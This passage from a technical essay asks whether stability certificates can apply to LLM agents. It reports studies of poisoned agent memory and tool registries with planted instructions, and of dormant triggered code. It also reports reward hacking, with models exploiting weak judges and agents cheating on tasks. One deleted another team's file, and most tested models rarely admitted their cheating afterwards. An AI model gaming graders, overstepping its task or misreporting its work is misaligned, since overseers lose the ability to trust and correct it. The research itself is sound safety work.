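Choosing each question's best-scoring draft would have gained 0.115, but the loop could not identify that draft from any of the signals it used. Some of this gain may come from random variation in the judge's scores. If all six drafts were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.09, the best-scoring draft would still score about 0.11 higher than the last on average. Shrivastava also notes that HotpotQA answers are short and often need only one draft, so revision might help more on longer tasks.

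### The proposals compared

| Proposal | State | Target set | Dynamics | Decrease proved for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Stability Index | Undefined; the score uses 50 interactions | The agent's early behaviour | Simulated | No states |
| Ethical entropy | The score itself | All responses in one class, good or bad | Constant drift, assumed for base models | No states |
| MAXS variance | Four simulated reasoning steps | None | Sampled | No states |
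| AOI compression | The shared context | An assumed fixed context | Assumed to contract | Contexts far enough from the target, by assumption |
| Fitted potential | Everything the agent retains | States with low potential | Estimated from samples | No states; 2,523 counterexamples |
| Embedding trajectories | The current sentence, seen through an embedding | A cluster found after the run | Unknown | No states |
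| Joint Lyapunov function | Effective coordinates of each model | A region around zero | Stated equations | All states of the equations where V is large |
| Distance between drafts | Undefined; the score uses two drafts | No further change | Unknown | No states |
| Rounds left | A counter | The loop has stopped | Known | Every round |

### Alerts, choices and stopping rules

A score can be useful without being a Lyapunov function, but each use needs its own evidence. Testing a stopping rule means comparing its cost and quality with those of simple alternatives on the same drafts, as Shrivastava did. Testing a score used to choose between possible next steps means removing it and seeing whether accuracy drops, as in the MAXS experiments. Similarity between successive outputs can also show that a loop has started repeating itself, which is a reason to stop it or change the prompt.

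An alarm needs measured rates of false alarms and missed failures on real runs. The twelve measures in the Agent Stability Index would probably be more informative on separate charts, where good results on other measures could not obscure a collapse in tool use. Fadli's classifier could support a more direct alarm than entropy does, because it already estimates the share of misaligned responses.

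An operator could also use the betting method that detected the slipping robot for this alarm, with flagged responses in place of slips. Suppose the operator decides that the classifier should flag at most 2% of responses. If the chance of a flag never exceeds 2%, regardless of what came before, the probability of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however long the agent runs. This guarantee doesn't require a Lyapunov function or a model of the agent, but it doesn't cover what the agent will do next.

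## Why are the conditions hard to meet for open-ended agents?

Some of the faults in the previous section were avoidable, such as using an alarm that one odd reply can trigger or a score that an agent can maximize by always being wrong. More care would not have produced the missing proofs, because an agent that uses tools keeps part of its state where its operator rarely looks, may have no state in which it ought to settle, and can rewrite the program that determines what it does next. All of these problems have partial remedies, which usually involve restricting the agent or proving something weaker than convergence.

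### State outside the conversation

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the program around it has to store what the agent will need later. This program keeps a registry that links each tool's name to the code that runs when the model calls it, a list of events that trigger other code, and a store of memories and files. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) studies how changes to these components affect an agent. In one example, an agent registers a date-formatting tool that puts the year first. A second agent later calls the tool on the assumption that the month comes first, and its analysis goes wrong, but standard logs show only a successful tool call.

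Wang planted false facts, preferences, instructions and a persona in agent systems, and had another model judge whether later replies reflected them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, replies still reflected the planted preferences and instructions in all ten runs after ten turns of other conversation. The number of runs showing the persona's sign-off fell from nine to one. Llama rejected the false facts from the start, although some other models kept accepting them. A score based on factual accuracy would therefore have missed the lasting effects of the planted preferences and instructions.

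The success rate was no more informative. Over 6,000 runs, behaviour drifted from the baseline by about 5% on average when hidden state could carry over, but the agents completed 74.4% to 74.7% of tasks whether or not it could.

In an appendix, Wang considers the candidate V(x) = ‖x − x*‖² and the condition

E[V(next state)] − V(x) < −αV(x) + β,

which is a decrease in expected value with an allowance β for noise. Here x* is a hypothetical state in which the agent follows the planted instructions. If the condition held, along with some technical assumptions, V would prove that the agent ends up near the behaviour an attacker chose. Wang presents this only as an interpretation, because researchers can't observe the full state of a deployed system or its transition probabilities, and so can't check the condition.

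One remedy is to record more of the state. In Wang's comparison, standard logs of tool calls, inputs, outputs and errors captured 25% of the relevant state, and adding registry changes, events and their effects raised this to 75%. These percentages follow from what Wang chose to include in each log, so we can't use them to estimate how much a better log would capture in a real deployment. Even a log that captures a high percentage of the state can miss the part that grows. In the system that halves x₁ and doubles x₂, for example, recording only x₁ captures half of the state but misses the growth in x₂.

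Control engineers often estimate the missing state from outputs, as the lidar drone's observer does. That requires detectability, which dormant code can violate. Suppose someone plants code that acts only when a user asks about invoices. Until a user does, the agent's replies match a clean agent's, so no estimator can distinguish the two from replies alone, no matter how many it receives. Reading the registry would reveal the difference.

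Direct recording is therefore the better remedy for software that the operator controls, because the operator can save the whole registry, memory and file system at every step. But everything the agent affects elsewhere remains hidden, such as other people's computers, the contents of their inboxes and what they now believe. A hosted model may also change without notice. The operator could treat all of this as a disturbance, but the certificate would then need a limit on the disturbance, like the plausible maximum that engineers can give for a gust of wind, and nobody has such a limit for the effect of the next email.

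### No state to settle in

An agent that has to fix one bug has a natural target, which is a program that passes its tests. An agent that has to keep making discoveries does not. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition of such systems. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be designs, proofs or game strategies. An observer who has seen the first t of them predicts artifact number T, with expected error ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if it is

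- novel: for every t and every later T, some artifact T′ beyond T has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T),
- learnable: for every T, the error ℓ(t, T) gets smaller as t increases towards T.

A television showing random noise is learnable, but it stops being novel once the observer has learned the noise's distribution. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels may stay novel, but it isn't learnable because earlier channels don't help predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues say that AlphaGo was both novel and learnable for human Go players during its training. They argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. If they are right, requiring such a system to settle would prevent it from doing what people want it for.

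As printed, though, the definition doesn't rule out convergence. Take the artifacts 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, where artifact t is 1 − 1/t, and an observer who predicts that every later number will equal the last one seen. The error is

ℓ(t, T) = 1/t − 1/T.

It grows with T and shrinks with t, so the system is open-ended for this observer. Yet the numbers converge to 1, and their distance d from 1 is a Lyapunov function because each step reduces it to d/(1 + d).

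An agent that stays open-ended forever can't converge if its artifacts are texts or programs and the system involves no randomness. A sequence of texts or programs converges only by reaching one and staying there, and after that the error ℓ(t, T) can't keep rising with T, as open-endedness requires.

Real systems may be open-ended only for a while. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent trained on 25 billion task variants in a simulated world, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month. A proof that AdA eventually levels off would have been little help in predicting what it would do during that month.

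Charles Conley's theorem, from the 1970s, applies to any system whose dynamics are continuous and whose set of states is closed and bounded. A state is *chain-recurrent* if the system can return to it with the help of one nudge per step, however small we require the nudges to be. Conley's theorem guarantees a continuous function V, called a complete Lyapunov function, that never rises and that falls at every step from any state that isn't chain-recurrent. V is constant among chain-recurrent states that can reach one another through such nudges.

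So a function of this kind always exists, but it may prove very little. If every state is chain-recurrent and can reach every other, V is the same everywhere. If a system keeps returning to a state without any nudges, no continuous function that never rises can fall there, because its value would have to be lower on the return visit than on the first.

A less obvious case is a system that always arrives at its target. Let x be a position on a circular track of length 1, with the target at the starting line, x = 0, and let

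x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 sin²(πx(t)).

Every trajectory on the circular track moves forwards and converges to the starting line, at 0. A trajectory that starts just past the line, at 0.01, takes about 200 steps to go almost all the way round to 0.99. No continuous V can fall at every state other than 0. A trajectory through 0.5 can have come from just past the line, where V is close to V(0), so V(0.5) would have to be below V(0). The same trajectory converges to the line, so V(0.5) would also have to be above V(0). The target isn't stable in Lyapunov's sense, because a tiny displacement past the line leads to a trip around the whole track. An agent that always finished its task, but sometimes went far astray after a small mistake, would have the same problem.

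When an agent's state consists of texts and files and the agent has no randomness, returning to exactly the same full state means it will repeat the same loop forever. Any V then returns to its starting value after each loop, so it cannot decrease at every step. For a random agent, no V can meet the Foster–Lyapunov condition if the agent has any chance of looping forever without reaching its target.

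The best response to these difficulties is to give up convergence and prove that the agent stays within a set of permitted states. Suppose an agent writes a new program every day, and a payment service refuses any purchase that would take the agent's total spending above £100. The agent never settles into a fixed state, but its total spending never exceeds £100. Barrier functions prove this kind of claim. Another option is to require convergence on each task separately, with a V that may rise again when the next request arrives.

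Operators often care most about these weaker claims. The claims still require defining the permitted set in terms of the state, which is easy for a spending limit but hard for a rule such as "never mislead the user".

### Agents that change themselves

Retraining a model changes the dynamics f, and editing a prompt or adding a tool can also change them. Some agents make these changes to themselves while they work.

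Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask when an agent that keeps revising its own work must run out of improvements. Suppose a quality score can't exceed B, and round t raises its expected value by ηₜ > 0. The gains add up to at most B minus the starting score, so they must shrink to zero. They can stay above some fixed positive amount only if the score has no upper bound.

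The ceiling depends on which changes the agent can reach, and that set may change even if nobody retrains the model, because the agent can rewrite its *scaffold* (the tools, tests and prompts around the model). For example, it might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use the script to check patches it couldn't check before. If the model's weights set a maximum quality for every possible scaffold, freezing them guarantees that improvement ends eventually, but not that behaviour is steady before then.

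This effect of scaffold changes is still a hypothesis. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose holding the model fixed and adding abilities to its scaffold one at a time, but they have not run the experiment. In their data, gains shrank over four rounds of revision on 55 real software issues, and the amount of changed code fell from commit to commit in 401 development sessions. But the amount of changed code also fell in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so the cause of the decline can't be determined from these data.

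Quality can also level off without reaching its target. The gains can shrink so fast that quality never gets near its maximum, as can happen with any V that falls without a sufficient margin.

An obvious response to changing dynamics is to certify each new version before it runs. For a single update this works, provided the new version starts in a state that its certificate covers. For a series of updates it can fail. Take the two versions

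f₁(x₁, x₂) = (2x₂, 0) and f₂(x₁, x₂) = (0, 2x₁).

Each version on its own reaches the origin within two steps from any state. V₁ = |x₁| + 3|x₂| is a valid Lyapunov function for f₁, and V₂ = 3|x₁| + |x₂| is one for f₂. But if the versions alternate, starting from (0, 1), the state doubles in size at every step:

| State | Version that runs next | Its V before the step | Its V after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
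| (0, 1) | f₁ | 3 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | f₂ | 6 | 4 |
| (0, 4) | f₁ | 12 | 8 |
| (8, 0) | f₂ | 24 | 16 |

Each version lowers its own V by a third, but V triples at each changeover. One remedy is to find a single function that falls under every version, but none exists in this example. Another is to run each version long enough to offset the rise at the next changeover, which takes two steps here. An agent that edits its tools every few minutes might not allow enough time, especially if verifying a version takes hours.

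Statistical guarantees have a similar problem. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies learners that can change the type of model they fit. In its main example, a learner classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that seems to help. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any labels on ten different points, so a perfect fit to ten points is no evidence that it will classify an eleventh correctly. If the degree can keep growing, the learner may never have enough data to guarantee accuracy on new points.

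The capacity of a family of predictors can be measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. One theorem shows that the usual learning guarantees survive self-modification if and only if the whole family of predictors that the learner could reach has bounded capacity. Bounding each version separately isn't enough, because a version with only one possible predictor has a capacity of zero, but a long series of such versions can include predictors that match every labelling.

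Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the learner within a capacity limit that depends on the amount of data. This rule preserves bounds on prediction error but does not ensure stability. Their theorem assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution, but an agent's actions can change the data it sees next.

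### What undecidability rules out

Suppose an agent's only job is to run a program and stop when the program finishes. A method that could tell, for every program, whether the agent reaches its stopped state would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

No general method can decide stability even for some much simpler kinds of systems. In 2001, Vincent Blondel and colleagues considered systems that multiply the state by a matrix and then clip each coordinate to a fixed range, as some small recurrent neural networks do. They proved that no program can decide, for every such system, whether all trajectories converge to zero. Without the clipping, checking the eigenvalues would be enough.

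*The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), proves a related limit for agents that propose updates to themselves. A program called the gate accepts or rejects each update. Ideally the gate would be *sound*, so that it accepts only real improvements, and *complete*, so that it never rejects one. No gate that always finishes can be both sound and complete for all programs.

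The proof constructs an update q that the gate classifies incorrectly. Suppose the current program outputs 0 on some test where the right answer is 1. On that test, q runs a copy of the gate on q's own code, which is possible by a classical theorem of Stephen Kleene. It then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

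Adding randomness to the gate doesn't avoid the theorem. If a gate flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time, a deterministic program can try every possible sequence of flips and return the more likely verdict. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to find, but q still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

Proofs about a particular agent are still possible. For example, a loop with a limit of six rounds stops within six rounds. A verifier also doesn't have to recognise every stable system for its certificates to be valid. The verifiers described earlier are sound but incomplete, and return "unknown" when they can't finish a proof. Similarly, Moser and colleagues describe gates that accept an update only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement, so they never accept a bad update, though they miss infinitely many good ones.

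They also show that a gate can be both sound and complete if it limits the time for each test and the number of proposals. The update q no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate within its own time limit, and the gate takes longer than that.

But the guarantee then applies only to the score under the time limit. For example, an agent might initially solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for any to count. If each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another, then after five updates the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. Accepting each update was correct by the score the gate uses, because each one raised it. Testing with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

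### The dispute over formal guarantees

Most of these remedies require a mathematical description of what the agent acts on and what it must not do. Researchers disagree about how much of the world such a description can cover.

Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment because tests of particular models rarely lead to general guarantees. Perrier proposes dividing an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to government regulation, each with its own measurements and controls. Perrier answers the objection that language models are too complex for this by arguing that control theory has methods for uncertain systems and that even approximate models can give useful limits on risk.

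Perrier's worked example shows how much such a model may leave out. It treats a model's weights w as the state and a safety measure as y = cᵀw + noise, where c is known. Standard methods then give an optimal controller. But a language model's behaviour isn't a known linear function of its weights, so the example assumes away the difficulty the critics have in mind. The printed controller for the weights also pulls them towards zero instead of their chosen target, an error that is easy to correct.

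*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader design. It combines a *world model* that predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that general AI should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, as drugs are.

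Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to a set of symbols and rules, not to the physical world. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. But according to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the proof did not cover the rest. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist, adds in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools. On this view, adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would still use formal verification as one method among several.

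Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this bound is only 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about one in 100,000, and someone would have to justify that figure for a world that includes people.

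They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would show that accurate world models are possible. But it wouldn't show that a model suitable for a safety guarantee is possible, because a dangerous system only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. A verifier also may not be able to use a model hidden in a network's weights.

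Their third answer is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can examine and test them. That is an advantage, but it doesn't settle whether building the model is the best use of effort. Hatfield-Dodds would rather analyse the specific threats directly.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for every behaviour in the range, without assigning probabilities. Real people will sometimes act outside the range if it is too narrow, but many useful properties become impossible to prove if it includes everything a person might do.

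Part of the disagreement is about how much to prove. Dickson asks what it would take to prove that a sequence produced by a DNA-making machine is harmless to people. That could require simulating a human body for years, whereas in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. A reader commenting on the article objects that the advocates had proposed something narrower, such as proving that the machine can't make certain listed pathogens. That is far more feasible, but it doesn't cover dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

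Safeguarded AI, a British research programme funded by the government agency ARIA, has since moved towards narrower targets. When it began in 2024, it aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in important applications, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to train specialised ones and would concentrate on verification tools.

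By May 2026, the new director, Ammann, judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses on verified software, starting with cybersecurity, and on control systems for infrastructure. It uses Lyapunov functions as its standard example of a certificate that is much easier to check than to find, which makes finding one a suitable task for AI. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the search for proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine. The critics' doubts also concern these specifications and assumptions.

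Dalrymple's leading example for the new direction was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A firewall's state is a set of tables in its memory, its dynamics are its code, and engineers can write down exactly which traffic it must block.

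## What happens when a system is optimised against its score?

A stability score can be informative when it is used only to warn of instability. But if the operator adjusts the agent's prompts, tools or weights until the warnings stop, the score may improve without the agent becoming any more stable. A certificate doesn't lose its value in this way, because any system that satisfies it is stable.

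### Why a certificate survives optimisation

Suppose that

x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + u(t),

where a policy may choose any action u whose size is at most 0.4|x|. The next state is at most 0.9|x| from the target at 0, so V = |x| falls by at least 10% at every step, whatever the policy does. We could train the policy to maximise profit, or even to keep V as high as possible, and the system would still converge.

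This holds only if the policy keeps u within its limit and the real system obeys the equation. A certificate for one fixed controller, like those for the drones, no longer applies after any retraining.

If the equation is only approximately right, optimisation can exploit the error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when policies rank differently in a model than in reality, and the policy's action probabilities can vary freely, some change improves the policy in the model and makes it worse in reality. Short horizons limit the damage. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's probability for any next-step event is off by at most δ, and g is the discount factor. Then one policy can't beat another by more than ε in the model and lose to it by more than ε in reality, as long as the horizon, 1/(1 − g), is below √(ε/δ). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, that allows a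 horizon of about 10 steps. For the same ε, a horizon of 100 steps needs δ to be about 0.00001.

A score has a weaker basis, since it agrees with the intended property only on behaviour people have seen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a usual pattern in training, in which a high score indicates real quality at first but stops indicating quality once the model moves into unfamiliar behaviour. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

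The scores for language-model agents are easy to game in this way. An agent can bring Shrivastava's distance between drafts to zero at once by returning the previous draft unchanged. It can raise Rath's Agent Stability Index by improving the easiest of the twelve measures and letting others fall. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that single scores generally have this problem, because one number gives an agent only one direction in which to improve, however elaborate the judge that produces it. Learned critics have the same weakness, since a policy trained to lower a critic's estimate is rewarded for reaching states where that estimate is too low.

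Training a neural Lyapunov function also optimises against a test, and finds the test's flaws just as readily. For example, the function V = 0 gets a perfect Lyapunov risk. The procedure is safe because the final check is sound, so it never accepts an invalid V, however many candidates the learner tries. A statistical test in its place that passes 1% of invalid candidates would accept about 10 of every 1,000. A faulty verifier also lacks the guarantee of a sound check, as the coding error in the aircraft certificate showed.

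### Selecting the best of many candidates

An operator who tries many versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest score is optimising against the score, even if no training is involved. Suppose the true quality of each version is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is the quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation. The score then has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, which most people would consider good.

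The highest-scoring of 1,000 versions has an average score of 4.6 but an average quality of only 2.3, because a high score can come from high quality or from noise, and here the two contribute equally. Quality still rises as the operator tries more versions, but only half as fast as the score.

Now suppose that one version in 1,000 has found a way to game the score. It gets a score of 10 although its quality is −5. The averages for the selected version become:

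| Versions tried | Score, noise only | Quality, noise only | Score, with gaming | Quality, with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | −5.0 |

With 1,000 versions, the selected one is on average much worse than a version picked at random. Checking the score beforehand would probably not have revealed the problem. The rare versions lower the score's correlation with quality only from 0.71 to 0.65, and a random sample of 300 versions has a 74% chance of including none of them.

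David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The noise-only columns show the regressional form, in which selecting on a noisy score also selects for noise. The other two columns show the extremal form, in which the usual relation between score and quality fails at the highest scores. In the causal form, someone changes the score without changing what it used to indicate. In the adversarial form, an agent looks for cases where the score and quality differ.

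### Which scores are safe to optimise?

In reinforcement learning, the score is a proxy reward that stands in for the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π),

where J is the expected total reward. Moving from π to π′ then improves the score and makes the real result worse.

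The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If it counts the attic and bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because any set of rooms that scores higher than another on this proxy is worth at least as many true points.

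That safety disappears if the robot can choose the probability of cleaning each room. Suppose it changes the probabilities for the three rooms from 0.5 each to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The proxy rises from 1.0 to 1.1, while the true value falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy's action probabilities can all vary at least slightly, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. The proof uses the fact that expected total reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Two linear functions that rank policies differently slope in different directions, so some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are close to the best, or almost deterministic, doesn't help, because such a change is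 still possible.

For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists except in a degenerate case, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that the original theorem omits. This suggests limiting the policies the optimiser can choose from.

Under this strict definition, a proxy counts as hackable even if the reversal is tiny or training would never reach it, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A narrower definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), covers proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. By that standard, the noisy score in the table is safe to optimise, but the score that some versions can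 game is not.

The effect of an error in the score also depends on how strongly the system is optimised. Developers often train a language model to maximise a reward while penalising it for moving away from the original model. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the optimal model's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by e^(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to calculate how much true reward is lost by optimising an imperfect proxy. The loss depends on e^(error/λ), so a weaker penalty magnifies the effect of the same error.

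Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer 0.1% of the time. The proxy overrates that answer by 1 point, which puts it 1 point above all the other answers. After optimal training, the model gives the bad answer 0.27% of the time with λ = 1, 13% with λ = 0.2 and 96% with λ = 0.1.

Averaging several reward models can help. If one of ten overrates the bad answer by 1 and the rest rate it the same as the other answers, the average error is 0.1, and the bad answer's rate at λ = 0.1 falls from 96% to 0.27%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n reward models, assuming that the errors average out to zero. If all ten models overrate the bad answer by 1, its rate stays at 96%.

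### Models that game their graders

Experiments on language models show the same divergence. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. During training, a judge model gave credit for each item on a checklist. Three stronger judges, not used in training, marked the same answers against the same checklist. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of newly credited items, weighted by importance, that all three outside judges rejected.

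With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger models trained on the medical questions with the weak judge showed the same rise. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that, with ordinary judges, scores from the training judge kept rising while scores from a better judge began to fall.

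A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicts whether a model will learn to exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) ran 36 training runs against seven judges, and the model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of them. In one comparison on hard problems, it exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. These rates don't apply to ordinary training, because Lyu and colleagues had deliberately planted worthless answers in the model's earlier training. In three control runs without those answers, the model didn't exploit the judge.

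*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which covers three professional domains, is more encouraging and concludes that training is robust to errors in the reward. This may be compatible with the discouraging results, since random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, while a model can learn to repeat an answer that a judge consistently overrates.

Deployed models also cheat on tests without any further training. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team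 was still using.

When the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models for cheating, it found that all of them cheated. AISI counts an action as cheating if it gives a shortcut to the goal and is either outside the task's scope or against its rules. In 475 runs per model on cybersecurity tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable way to detect cheating. AISI reports that they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

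A low rate of exploits on one set of tasks may not hold on another. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on tasks that require several steps with tools. Simple improvements to the test environment cut the rate of exploits by 88%, or 5.7 percentage points, without lowering the success rate. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

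Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see other agents' work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", so an operator who catches a cheat also needs to remove it from the shared record.

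### Scores kept out of training

One response is to keep a second score that is not used in training or selection. In the example with 1,000 versions and noise only, the winner's first score averages 4.6. A new score with independent noise averages 2.3, which is the winner's average true quality, because the selection did not depend on the new noise.

The experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues supports this. With the weak judge, the training score ended at or near its peak, so it gave no reason to stop. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, so a developer who watched them could have stopped in time.

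They also tested a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the checklist, and the signal measures how probable those answers are under the same model without it. Within each run, the signal correlated with the outside judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them.

A separate score helps less if it omits the same things as the training score, as when both judges use the same incomplete checklist. Even after the model was trained with the strong judge, judges using the checklist preferred it to the original, while judges without the checklist preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the checklist rewarded mainly completeness. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that hidden tests in programming tasks added very little to what a language-model judge could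 already detect.

A separate score also becomes less reliable when it is used to choose between systems. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a developer could still use the test results to choose which model to release. Suppose an operator retests ten equally good finalists with the second score and keeps the highest scorer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the winner's second score overstates its quality by about 1.5 on average. An unbiased estimate requires a third score that played no part in either choice.

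## Which parts of an agent system can be certified?

Nobody has certified an open-ended agent as a whole, but some proofs cover parts of such systems. They can show, for example, that a loop must end or that a harmful update is unlikely to be accepted. Each proof relies on a small state that engineers can write down, a property they can state exactly, and a component that enforces that property.

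### Loops that must end

In 1949 Alan Turing gave a talk in Cambridge on checking that a program is correct. According to *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019), he proved that his example program would finish, using an expression that was always a non-negative integer and fell at every step. If such an expression starts at 50, the program can take at most 50 steps. Robert Floyd popularised the method in 1967, and computer scientists now call the expression a *ranking function*.

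A ranking function is a Lyapunov function for halting, where the target set is the set of states in which the program has stopped. It doesn't need to be continuous. If its values are integers, each decrease is at least 1, which provides the margin, but real values need an explicit margin because a sequence such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on can decrease forever.

Floyd's theorem also allows values that aren't numbers, provided that no sequence of them can fall forever. Pairs, for example, are useful for nested loops. Suppose an agent tracks (tasks left, retries left) and compares pairs by the first entry, using the second only to break ties. A retry lowers the second entry. Finishing a task lowers the first, so moving from (3, 0) to (2, 1000) counts as a fall even though the retries went up. The agent must eventually stop, but if each new task can come with any number of retries, there is no limit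 known in advance on how long it will take.

*Proving programs terminate using well orderings, Ramsey Theory, and Matrices* (2011) gives the short proof: an infinite run would produce an infinite falling sequence, which can't exist. Conversely, if a deterministic program always ends, the number of steps remaining is a ranking function. *The Automatic Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions* (2010) notes that no algorithm can therefore decide in general whether a ranking function exists, since none can decide whether a program halts. Practical tools search a restricted class, such as the linear functions that *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) covers.

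Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, search a wider class by training small neural networks. One of their examples is a loop that adds 1 to x for as long as x < y or x < z. No linear function works. For instance, y + z − x falls at every step but has no lower limit: it is −1,000 when x = 0, y = 1 and z = −1,001, and the loop is still running. Their network learned

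f(x, y, z) = max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0),

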